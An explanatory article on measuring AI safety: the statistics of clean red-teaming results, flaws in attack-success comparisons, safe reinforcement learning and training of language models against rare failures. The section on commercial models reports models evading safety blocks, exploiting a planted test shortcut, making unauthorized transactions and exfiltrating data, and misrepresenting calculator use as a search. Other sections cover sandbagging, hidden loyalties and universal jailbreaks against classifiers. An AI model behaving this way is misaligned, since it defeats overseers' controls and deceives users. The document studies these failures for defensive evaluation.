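Engineers can also repair a failure once they know about it. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI built safeguards against this and a test that detects when the output departs from the approved voices. Before releasing an earlier image generator, OpenAI also closed a gap that red-teamers had found in its defenses against sexual images. Neither repair required estimating how often the failure would occur.

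A search by curious people can also uncover kinds of failure that no one had defined. Safety training, statistical bounds and proofs all deal with failures that someone has already defined. In the voice example, Ahmad and colleagues describe the imitation of users as a new risk that testing uncovered.

A collection of failures doesn't give a failure rate, however. The 3.7 percent that Perez and colleagues found applies to questions written by their model, which users might never ask. Once a developer has trained a system on the prompts that made it fail, good behavior on those prompts is weak evidence of how it will behave on others. The developer needs new prompts to measure the improvement.

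### What a clean result is worth

CSET cautions that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists, but that finding nothing does not prove there are none. Dijkstra said much the same about testing. CSET recommends treating red-teaming results as "a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions."

This is correct, but evidence can fall short of proof and still be strong. Kaur calculates how strong by comparing two hypotheses about a system, one that it fails at some rate p and the other that it fails half as often. If it passes n independent tests without a failure, the likelihood ratio is

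Λ = ((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))ⁿ.

Λ is the probability of a clean result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower rate. Multiplying the earlier odds of the higher rate by Λ gives the new odds. A clean result is strong evidence for the lower rate if Λ is near 0 and almost no evidence if Λ is near 1.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. The table shows how much finding no failures on that many prompts should change the beliefs of someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely.

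| Higher rate | Lower rate | Likelihood ratio | Chance of the higher rate afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 0.073 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.77 | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.974 | 49% |

If a model fails on 1 percent of prompts, we would expect about five failures in 520 prompts, so seeing none is evidence that the true rate is lower. If it fails on one in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failures is 95 percent, compared with 97 percent at half that rate, so a clean result does little to distinguish between those two rates.

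Kaur also finds that at a rate of 1 percent, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. One failure in 520 is fewer than expected under either hypothesis, so it too favors the lower rate. It divides the odds of the higher rate by about 7, while a clean result divides them by about 14. A single failure favors the higher rate only when that rate is below about one in 375. At one in 10,000, a single failure nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate, while a clean result lowers them by less than 3 percent. A single failure also shows that the behavior exists, whatever its rate.

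### How many prompts each claim needs

Kaur turns the formula around to find how many clean, independent tests a developer needs before making a given claim.

| Claim after a clean result | Rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The odds of this rate, against half of it, have fallen 2-fold | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A system with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
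| The odds have fallen 10-fold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds have fallen 100-fold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

A test of any size that finds no harmful answers still supports the rule-of-three upper limit on their rate, which is 0.57 percent for 520 prompts. Kaur recommends that a developer worried about a rate of one in 10,000 report this limit instead of announcing that the test found none.

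How far the odds need to fall depends on the stakes. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe system 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts with even odds that the system is unsafe. The regulator should then require those odds to fall 100-fold, which takes 915 prompts if the worrying failure rate is 1 percent and about 92,000 if it is one in 10,000.

If developers can run at most 100,000 prompts, they cannot detect even a 2-fold reduction in failure rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that in such cases developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. A more sensitive scorer can sometimes help, because counting borderline answers as failures raises the rate that the test has to detect.

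The table makes several assumptions:

- The alternative is a system that fails half as often. Against a system that never fails, the 2-fold, 10-fold and 100-fold claims would need about half as many prompts.
- The tests are independent. Families of similar prompts count for less, as they do in a statistical bound.
- The scorer recognizes failures when they occur.
- The prompts represent the use that the claim is about. Kaur found that the prompts in AdvBench and a similar benchmark were more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries. Attackers' prompts may be closer to the benchmarks, but Kaur knew of no large public collection with which to check.

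Showing that a system has improved can take more prompts than setting an upper bound on its failure rate. If 299 prompts produce no failures, a developer can rule out a failure rate of 1 percent or more with 95 percent confidence. The developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each version of the system to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 1 percent to 0.5 percent.

### Telling safe systems from unsafe ones

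A skilled red team doesn't work through a fixed list of prompts. It adapts, so Kaur replaces the failure rates with two probabilities that describe the team's whole campaign. Let q₁ be the probability that the campaign finds a failure in an unsafe system, and q₀ the probability that it reports one in an acceptably safe system. After n independent campaigns without a finding, the likelihood ratio is

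Λ = ((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))ⁿ.

Suppose a red team finds a failure in 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of safe ones. If one campaign finds no failure, the odds that the system is unsafe fall 9-fold. For a failure rate of one in 1,000, it would take about 4,400 prompts from a fixed list, all without a failure, to get the same evidence.

Another team also succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe systems, but it succeeds against 85 percent of safe ones too, perhaps because it counts trivial lapses or its scorer raises false alarms. One clean campaign by this team cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Five in a row cut them less than 8-fold, which is still less than one clean campaign by the other team does. Both teams could truthfully advertise a 90 percent attack success rate. Kaur made up these figures to illustrate the formula, but they show why a developer should hire a team for its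 ability to tell safe systems from unsafe ones.

To estimate q₁, testers need a positive control, a model known to have the problem they are looking for. If a team can't find the problem in that model, failing to find it in another is only weak evidence that it is absent. CSET similarly suggests that tests of a model's safeguards might always include a version of the model without them. But a model without safeguards is easy to break, and a team that breaks it may still miss a rare weakness in a model that has them.

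Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built harder controls in *AuditBench* by training 56 models to have hidden behaviors, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and to avoid admitting to them. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. One of the guesses was right in 35.5 percent of runs when the investigator could only chat with the model, and in 58.0 percent when it also had the best additional tool.

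Even if this investigator never raised a false alarm about a safe model, a search with its best tool that found nothing would cut the odds of a hidden behavior by a factor of only 2.4. That factor also depends on the choice of control. The best tool led to a correct guess in 87 percent of runs on one group of models, but it gave little advantage on models that had learned the behavior from examples and then had the strongest training against confessing. A tester who measured q₁ on the easier group would overrate a clean result on a model like those in the harder group. Kaur adds that the estimate of q₁ will be too high if the system under test can tell that it is being tested and the control cannot.

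Testers also need safe controls to estimate q₀. In the main exercise in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), testers looked for models that hid their abilities. In the first phase, they wrongly flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two that were hiding their abilities.

Using the formula also requires counting trials correctly. If an expert sends a hundred prompts and bases each on the answers to the ones before, the whole campaign is one trial. If it finds no failures, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that such a campaign has less than a 95 percent chance of finding one. Counting the prompts as a hundred independent trials would make the failure rate appear to be below 3 percent with the same confidence. A second trial has to start from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed and no knowledge of the first.

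Users would want to know what share of a model's answers are harmful, but even published counts can leave this unclear. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful behavior on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful answers. If only those four prompts produced any, between 0.24 and 1.2 percent of the answers were harmful.

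### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Attack success rates can show that one model is safer than another only if they measure the same thing and both measure it accurately. Developers often cite a lower rate as proof that a new model is safer, but Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such comparisons often don't support that conclusion.

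Huang and colleagues, for example, reported that their new attack succeeded on 89 percent of requests and an older one on 31 percent. But they collected 392 answers to each request for the new attack and judged the one that looked most harmful, while they collected only one answer to each request for the older attack. If every answer has a 1 percent chance of being harmful, 392 tries will produce at least one harmful answer 98 percent of the time, so the two figures don't show which attack is better.

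The requests may also be less harmful than their labels suggest. A test by Chu and colleagues counted a helpful answer as a failure even when the question was how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. The test also had ten requests about political activities. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80 percent in this category as evidence that OpenAI's policy was failing, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break the policy for only one of the ten requests.

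Scoring errors can make equally safe systems look different. Suppose two systems each give harmful answers to half of a set of requests. For System A, the scorer catches 76 percent of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 16 percent of the harmless ones. For System B, the figures are 90 and 30 percent. The scorer is right 80 percent of the time for both, but the measured rate of harmful answers is 46 percent for A and 60 percent for B.

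False alarms distort the measured failure rate even more when failures are rare. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful and the scorer catches 90 percent of those but also flags 1 percent of harmless answers, the measured rate is 1.09 percent. Halving the number of harmful answers would lower it only to 1.04 percent, so the improvement would be hard to detect.

Researchers also disagree about what a successful attack is. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, 23 gave none, and most of the rest took one from earlier work or left the decision to the scoring model.

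Wan and colleagues then had eight automated scorers rate the same answers. The table shows how two of the scorers and one human reviewer judged 520 answers from each of two models under the same attack.

| Scorer | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| Human reviewer | 4.2% | 5.0% |

A researcher who used the HarmBench classifier would probably call Llama 3 the safer model, and one who used OpenAI's tool would say the opposite. Only the difference found with OpenAI's tool was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and it came mostly from the tool's mistakes. The tool flagged 34 answers from Llama 3 that the reviewer did not count as harmful, and 32 of them were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The HarmBench classifier missed 14 of Llama 3's answers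 to requests for misinformation.

The measured success rate also depends on the threshold. One scorer rated answers from 1 to 5. Counting ratings of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6 percent, while counting only 5s gave 1.3 percent.

Large differences are more trustworthy. Wan and colleagues also tested a second attack, and its success rate was 58 to 91 percentage points higher than the first's under all eight scorers. If an attack's success rate falls from 80 percent on a developer's old model to 5 percent on the new one, with the same number of tries and the same scorer, the developer has good evidence of improvement against that attack. A fall from 5 percent to 4 percent could easily come from the scoring.

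### What a developer should report

Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers state their definition of harm, check the scorer against a small sample labeled by people, and report the exact scoring instructions and threshold. When comparing models, researchers should consider using more than one scorer. Chouldechova and colleagues add that researchers should report the scorer's accuracy separately for each system and each attack.

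Kaur proposes a form with 22 entries, which a developer would fill in for each kind of harm before using a clean result as evidence of safety. It covers:

- the threat model, the procedure and what counts as one trial
- the exact numbers of trials and failures, the number of answers per prompt, and how strongly related prompts are correlated
- the upper limit on the failure rate, and the smallest difference the test could reliably detect
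- q₁, q₀ and the controls used to measure them
- the likelihood ratio, the ratio needed for a decision, and the strongest claim that the result supports
- how closely the prompts match real use, and how the system does on reworded prompts and unfamiliar kinds of attack

If a harm may be too rare for any affordable test to detect, the developer would have to say so and name the other evidence it relies on. Developers already have most of the numbers the form requires, but they seldom publish them. In nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one yes-or-no harm rate with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

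## Does safety training ever bring failures to zero?

If training could bring a failure rate to exactly zero, people who want fewer failures and people who want proof would disagree much less. In theory, training sometimes can, as Wagner and colleagues proved for an idealized version of their algorithm, SB-TRPO. They then trained neural networks with a practical version and with ten established methods, and measured the share of runs with no violations.

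### Simulated robots with a cost limit of zero

The seven tasks come from Safety Gymnasium. In Car Circle, a small wheeled robot earns reward for driving fast around a circle, and leaving a marked area counts as a safety violation. In Car Goal, the same robot has to reach a target without touching hazards or knocking into vases. Other tasks involve pushing a box, or hopping or swimming without breaking a speed limit. Wagner and colleagues chose the hardest level of the driving and pushing tasks, which has the most hazards.

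They set the cost limit of the ten established methods to zero. They trained every method five times from different random starting points, for 20 million time steps each time. They then measured its behavior over the last 50 runs of each training session. The table shows four of the methods. "Safe reward" is the average reward when every run with a violation counts as zero.

| Method | Car Circle: runs with no violation | Car Circle: safe reward | Car Goal: runs with no violation | Car Goal: safe reward |
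|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 99% | 7.5 | 66% | 1.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 81% | 11 | 75% | 0.23 |
| CPO | 99% | 0.96 | 82% | −0.73 |
| C-TRPO | 97% | 0.54 | 89% | −1.9 |

On Car Goal, SB-TRPO had a violation in about a third of its runs. Six of the ten other methods were safer, but mostly because they failed at the task. Four of the six had negative rewards, which in this task means the robot tended to move away from the target. The other two earned about a sixth of SB-TRPO's safe reward. In videos of the trained robots, CPO and C-TRPO avoided the area containing the target and the hazards. Even C-TRPO, the safest method on this task, had a violation in 11 percent of its runs.

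Failure rates were much closer to zero on the easiest tasks. In Hopper Velocity, SB-TRPO's share of runs without a violation rounds to 100 percent, but its average cost was 0.00028, so at least one run broke the speed limit. CPO's measured cost was 0.0. If that figure comes from 250 runs without a violation, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 1.2 percent, so the result does not show that the robot never breaks the limit.

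Wagner and colleagues also retrained four of the established methods with a cost limit of 15. On Car Circle, CPO's share of runs without a violation fell from 99 to 54 percent. On Swimmer Velocity, it fell from 99 to 0.1 percent, and the other three methods had violations in nearly every run too. These results would be expected if the best policy incurs as much cost as the limit allows.

On Car Circle, the higher limit gave the robots room to learn the task, and safe reward rose from 0.96 to 8.3 for CPO and from 0.54 to 11 for C-TRPO. This is an exception to Wagner and colleagues' conclusion that on the easier tasks the higher limit made the robots less safe without substantially improving rewards, though the conclusion does hold for Swimmer Velocity. A developer who can tolerate some violations might reasonably choose the higher limit. Preventing all violations would take more than a limit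 of zero, since several methods with that limit still failed often.

The remaining failures on the hard tasks may not be permanent. On another task, Point Button, SB-TRPO kept getting safer and earning more reward when Wagner and colleagues trained it for more than twice as long. The algorithm also becomes more cautious when each update must achieve a larger share of the available cost reduction. For one variant, raising this share from 75 to 80 percent increased the proportion of Car Goal runs without violations from 40 to 62 percent, but reduced safe reward from 5.9 to 2.3. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding other safeguards when such a robot is deployed.

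### Language models trained to be less harmful

In 2023, Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, a way to train chatbots using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Like the Seldonian method for chatbots described earlier, it scores helpfulness and harm with separate models and limits the average harm score, but it has no final statistical test.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, try to control the whole distribution of harm scores instead of the average. They aim for stochastic dominance, which means that for every threshold t, the new model is no more likely than the old one to give an answer with a harm score above t. Dominance would support a claim of reduction wherever readers set the threshold for harm. It would still permit failures, because it only requires the new model to do no worse than the old one.

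The actual training goal is looser. Training ranks each model's harm scores, compares scores of equal rank, and averages the gaps, counting only the ranks at which the new model does better. A model could meet this goal and still be worse than the old one on its most harmful answers. Chittepu and colleagues report that the gaps at ranks where the new model does worse typically shrink toward zero by the end of training. They also tried weighting some ranks more than others.

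The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, and tested it on prompts from the safety dataset BeaverTails. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Model | Answers scored as safe |
|---|---|
| Before safety training | 55% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% |
| Dominance, all ranks weighted equally | 92% |
| Dominance, weight on a single rank | 88% |
| Dominance, weight on the most harmful answers (CVaR) | 97% |

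The best version cut harmful answers from 7 percent under Safe RLHF to 3 percent. However, the same scoring model guided the training and judged the results, so all of the trained models may look safer than they are. Chittepu and colleagues also used an independent judge, GPT-4o-mini, on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training. It rated the best version less harmful than Safe RLHF on 29 percent of prompts, more harmful on 25 percent, and equal on the rest. These shares varied by about seven percentage points between training runs, so the small difference could be due to chance.

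Liu and colleagues built a model that lets users choose how cautious it is, and measured how harmful its worst answers were. Most of their results come from a very small model, Pythia-70M. They reversed the sign of the harm score, so higher numbers are safer. Over the worst 20 percent of answers, the original model averaged −2.83. A model trained by an earlier method to improve its worst 90 percent of answers averaged 5.57, and one trained specifically for the worst 20 percent averaged 8.58. The adjustable model averaged 8.54, nearly the same as the model trained for the worst 20 percent.

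Concentrating on the worst answers clearly improved them. But these results are averages over a fifth of the answers, and one terrible answer in every thousand would hardly change the averages, so they don't show how many harmful answers remain.

### Commercial models, in tests and in real use

Newer commercial models show large reductions too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on office tasks in which ambiguous instructions and complex permissions make mistakes likely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which consists of instructions for when the model should stop and ask the user. The policy is on by default for users.

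| Misaligned outcome | Sol, without policy | Astra, without policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Astra caused no measured service disruptions without the policy but caused some with it, even though the policy was supposed to make Astra safer. So a zero on one version of a test doesn't guarantee a zero on another. The table also rounds to a tenth of a percent, so 0.0 could mean a rate of almost one in 2,000.

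Other tests in the system card show the same unevenness. When a second model had just blocked an action as unsafe, Sol tried to get around the block in 5 percent of trials and Astra in none. When the working environment gave a warning, such as an "access denied" error, Sol tried to get around it in 64 percent of trials and Astra in 19 percent. A model that never evades one kind of barrier may therefore often evade another. OpenAI cautions that seeing no failures in these tests doesn't establish that Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere.

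OpenAI also gave the models very hard hacking problems and planted a tempting shortcut in the testing system. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4 percent of trials and Astra in none. Ryan Greenblatt, who had investigated the incident that led OpenAI to create this test, said in a comment quoted by the news outlet Transformer that he did "not find it encouraging" to see specific misbehaviors fall from a high rate to about zero. A possible concern is that training has fixed the behaviors developers know to look for and left related ones in place. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to target this test, although it does penalize cheating in other tasks.

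Anthropic's models have also improved from one version to the next. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the failure rate on a test of destructive actions was 25.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2 percent for Opus 4.6 and 0.8 percent for Mythos Preview. The rate fell about 31-fold across the three models, but Mythos Preview still failed about once in 125 trials.

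These tests deliberately provoke failures, so their failure rates are much higher than users would normally see. Rates from real conversations are scarcer. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reported on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. A grading model checked the last answer in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehavior. The sample excluded business accounts, programming agents and conversations with attached files.

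In "calculator hacking," a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. This first appeared in GPT-5.1 and still occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, two releases later in the study. At that rate, a service that gives a million such answers a day would have about 350 failures a day. Before seeing the production data, Williams and colleagues had forecast 1.7 per 100,000.

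New releases did not reduce every kind of misbehavior. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5 in 9 of the 20 categories. Williams and colleagues found no new kind of misbehavior in GPT-5.4's conversations, but they designed the search to detect only kinds that occur at least about three times per 100,000 answers.

### Why some failures remain

Part of the explanation is the softmax formula, which turns the network's score zᵢ for each token i into a probability:

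pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Exponentials are never zero, so even a token that scores 20 below the best one can have a probability of about two in a billion. The robots in Wagner and colleagues' experiments draw their actions from a bell curve, which also gives every range of actions some probability.

This explains why a rate isn't exactly zero, but probabilities of two in a billion can't account for failures in 3 percent of answers or a third of runs. A more important reason is that the training signal weakens as failures become rare.

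Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability p, and the reward is 0 for a harmful answer and 1 for a harmless one. The model controls p through a single score z, with p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The expected reward is 1 − p, and its slope with respect to z is −p(1 − p). When p is small, each training step therefore lowers z by about ηp, where η is the step size. Lowering z by that much reduces p by only about ηp². After t steps,

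1/p(t) ≈ 1/p(0) + ηt.

With η = 1, going from one failure in 100 to one in 1,000 takes 900 steps. Getting to one in 10,000 takes another 9,000, and getting from there to one in a million takes another 990,000. The probability of failure keeps falling but never reaches zero.

Methods that rescale their steps can avoid this slowdown when given the exact slope. Real training has to estimate the slope from samples, and most samples contain no failures once failures are rare. A batch of 1,000 answers has about a 63 percent chance of containing at least one failure when the failure rate is one in 1,000, but only about a 0.1 percent chance when the rate is one in a million. Many methods compare each answer's reward with the average for other answers to the same prompt. If all the answers are harmless and score the same, the update is zero.

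Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that training can also reduce a harmful answer's probability indirectly. Other answers may become more likely, leaving less probability for the harmful one, or the model may learn to avoid it from similar harmful answers. The size of this reduction depends on how well the model generalizes, and the developer can't count on it for kinds of failure that never come up in training.

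The robots have the same difficulty. In Car Goal, touching a hazard has a cost of 1 but passing a millimeter away has a cost of 0, so training provides little signal about near misses. Once a robot seems safe, SB-TRPO concentrates on reward, which can lead the robot back toward unsafe behavior. Wagner and colleagues saw this in Car Circle, where policies with almost no cost sometimes began to violate the limit again before recovering.

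If the scoring model doesn't recognize a failure, training gets no signal to reduce it, even if it happens in every batch. Training may also make the failure more common if answers that contain it score well for helpfulness.

### Training on failures that rarely occur

One remedy for the fading training signal is to produce the rare failures on purpose. RePULSe, a method from Zhao and colleagues, trains a second language model to imitate the original model's bad answers. It reweights the second model's samples to favor the bad answers that the original model is most likely to give, then trains the original model to make those answers less likely. The original model also continues ordinary reinforcement learning so that its normal answers stay good.

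In a toy experiment, Zhao and colleagues had a small model complete the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens. A completion counted as bad if it contained any token from a list of mostly swear words. Because the completions were so short, the researchers could calculate the total probability of a bad one instead of estimating it. Standard methods reduced this probability quickly at first, but little after that. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

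RePULSe was also compared with other methods for training models with 135 million and one billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. The other methods included the standard methods PPO and REINFORCE, and a version of RePULSe without the second model. An answer counted as bad if a reward model scored it below a fixed threshold. RePULSe achieved a better balance between average performance and the probability of bad answers, although it made only half as many updates to the main model. Attacks that added an optimized string of tokens to the prompt also appeared to succeed less often against models trained with RePULSe.

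The method has the same weakness at a lower failure rate. If the first model rarely gives bad answers to begin with, the second model has little to learn from, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. They leave testing whether RePULSe helps with the largest models to future work. Red-teaming can supply more bad answers by finding prompts that often cause them, but only for weaknesses the red team finds.

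### Removing a behavior by construction

People who favor proof can reply that training is the wrong tool for reaching zero. A program can block an output by setting its probability to zero before the model chooses. In the toy experiment, blocking the listed tokens would have eliminated the bad completions without any training, but the model could still have insulted the man with words that weren't on the list.

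The same approach works for any action that an ordinary program can recognize and stop in time. Astra's unauthorized transactions are an example. The confirmation policy, under which the model is asked to get approval, reduced their rate from 6.8 to 4.3 percent. A separate payment program like the one described earlier would prevent the rest if it worked correctly and the agent had no other way to pay.

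| Behavior | What could remove it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Paying without approval | A payment program that requires the user's approval | The user approves a fraudulent payment |
| Deleting company records | Read-only access to the records | The agent misreports what they contain |
| Driving into a known drop | A shield based on an accurate model of the robot | The floor is more slippery than the model allows |
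| Writing a forbidden word | A check on the text before it reaches the user | The model expresses the same idea in other words |
| Giving dangerous advice | No complete rule | Harm depends on the meaning and the reader |
| Deceiving a user | No complete rule | A program can't check every claim against the facts |

Some of these restrictions would make a system much less useful. An agent that can't send anything can't leak data, but it also can't send email. Letting it email only approved addresses would stop leaks to strangers, though it could still send a confidential file to the wrong colleague.

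Calculator hacking involves both kinds of behavior. A developer could prevent the model from using the browser as a calculator by making the browser reject sums, but the model could still do the sum some other way and tell the user it had looked up the answer.

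## When is a low failure rate low enough?

When no program can block a behavior, developers can lower the failure rate but probably can't bring it to zero. Whether a low rate is good enough depends on how often people use the system, whether anyone is trying to make it fail, and how much harm a failure does. One failure in 100,000 would be excellent if the failure were a chatbot recommending a closed restaurant, but alarming if it were helping someone make a biological weapon.

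### Forecasting the worst query

Suppose a chatbot handles a million conversations a day, and its operator will accept one failure of a certain kind in ten years. The failure rate must be below about one in 3.65 billion, and by the rule of three, showing this would take about 11 billion trials without a failure. No developer can run that many before release, so Jones and colleagues try to forecast failures at large scale from a small test.

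Jones and colleagues use the fact that some queries are much riskier than others. The riskiest query in a test of 1,000 shows roughly how risky the top tenth of a percent are. A service that receives 100,000 queries can also expect about one from the top thousandth of a percent, which the test probably missed. Their method estimates how risky such queries are by extending the trend among the riskiest queries in the test.

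They first measure each test query's failure probability p and convert it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

A higher p gives a higher score. According to extreme value theory, a branch of statistics used to study events like record floods, the highest values in a large sample usually follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the share of queries scoring above ψ falls exponentially as ψ rises. The logarithm of that share then falls in a straight line as ψ rises, and they fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. They extend the line to find the score that one query in n should exceed, then convert that score back to a probability.

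For example, suppose one query in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be 4.5 for one query in 10,000 and about 3.4 for one in 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would then produce a failure about once in 2,400 tries, compared with about once in a million for the riskiest in a test of 1,000.

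Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries about each substance, and used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computing time, they counted only one particular harmful sentence as a failure. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 50, though 72 percent were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent typically missed by a factor of more than 3,000. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was typically off by a factor of about 250. Underestimates are the dangerous errors, and they made up 34 percent of the forecasts, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method.

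The method did better in a smaller but more realistic experiment. Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a keyword that gave away useful information. The typical error was a factor of about 1.5. They also forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, depending on the standing instructions a developer had given it. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points when the model had not favored the bad answer under any of the instructions in the test, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

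Such a forecast can warn a developer that a clean test is misleading, but it isn't a bound claim. It depends on ten data points and has no stated margin of error. The experiments covered deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion a day requires extrapolating a millionfold. Like a statistical bound, the forecast assumes the same mix of queries in the test and in use, but Jones and colleagues point out that adversaries may adjust their queries to the model.

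### Someone who keeps trying

An attacker can choose how many times to try. The table shows the chance that at least one of many independent tries succeeds.

| Failure rate per try | 10,000 tries | 100,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 63% |

People who want proof can point out that after a tenfold reduction, an attacker can still get the same 63 percent chance of a failure by making ten times as many tries. People who favor lowering the rate can reply that the attack now costs ten times as much. Both are right, and which point matters more depends on the attacker. If each try costs a cent, the average cost of a success rises from $100 to $1,000, which would deter many bored teenagers but not a well-funded criminal group.

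Lowering the failure rate helps more if the operator can also catch attackers. Suppose each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of getting the attacker's account banned. The attacker's chance of succeeding before the ban is about 9 percent at a failure rate of one in 10,000, and about 1 percent at one in 100,000. The attacker can't make up for the lower rate by continuing to try from the same account, and has to open new ones. With 100 accounts, the chance of success at the lower rate rises to 63 percent, so the operator also needs to make accounts hard to get.

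When the failure rate is high, even a large reduction adds only a few tries to the number an attacker needs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Astra failed to refuse almost five times less often, but if tries were independent, an attacker would still need only about 12 tries on average to get a request past its refusals, up from between two and three. Refusals are only one of OpenAI's defenses, so these figures don't show how often an attack on the whole system would succeed.

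Real attempts are rarely independent, because attackers learn from what almost worked, and someone who finds a reliable technique can reuse it or publish it. The worst case is a universal jailbreak, which works on most harmful requests of a certain kind. A failure rate measured before anyone finds such a jailbreak is a poor guide to the rate afterward, so companies also measure how long skilled people need to find one.

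### What bug bounties have found

Anthropic protects some of its models with Constitutional Classifiers, filters that look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It has paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates that participants in the first program spent 4,720 hours on the search, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None found a universal jailbreak.

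A public challenge in February 2025 had a different result. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats, and four teams passed all eight levels. One of these teams used a universal jailbreak, and another used a borderline universal one.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four later bounty exercises, each on a different version of the filters. In the paper, an attack counts as high-risk if, on more than five of eight test questions, it gets an answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

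| Version | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the production version and had one high-risk success, which took 30 hours to find. Attacks on it had the lowest success rate of the four, at about one per 198,000 attempts, compared with one per 53,000 for the last generation. But a rate based on a single success is weak evidence of improvement. At the last generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 successes on average, with a 12 percent chance of at most one. This calculation also assumes the attempts were independent, but each participant built on earlier attempts.

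A system can be vulnerable even when a test finds no successful attack, as the two-stage cascade shows. Nobody in the bounty program found an attack that got it to answer all eight questions, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. Attackers have also beaten other defenses whose reported attack success rates were once near zero.

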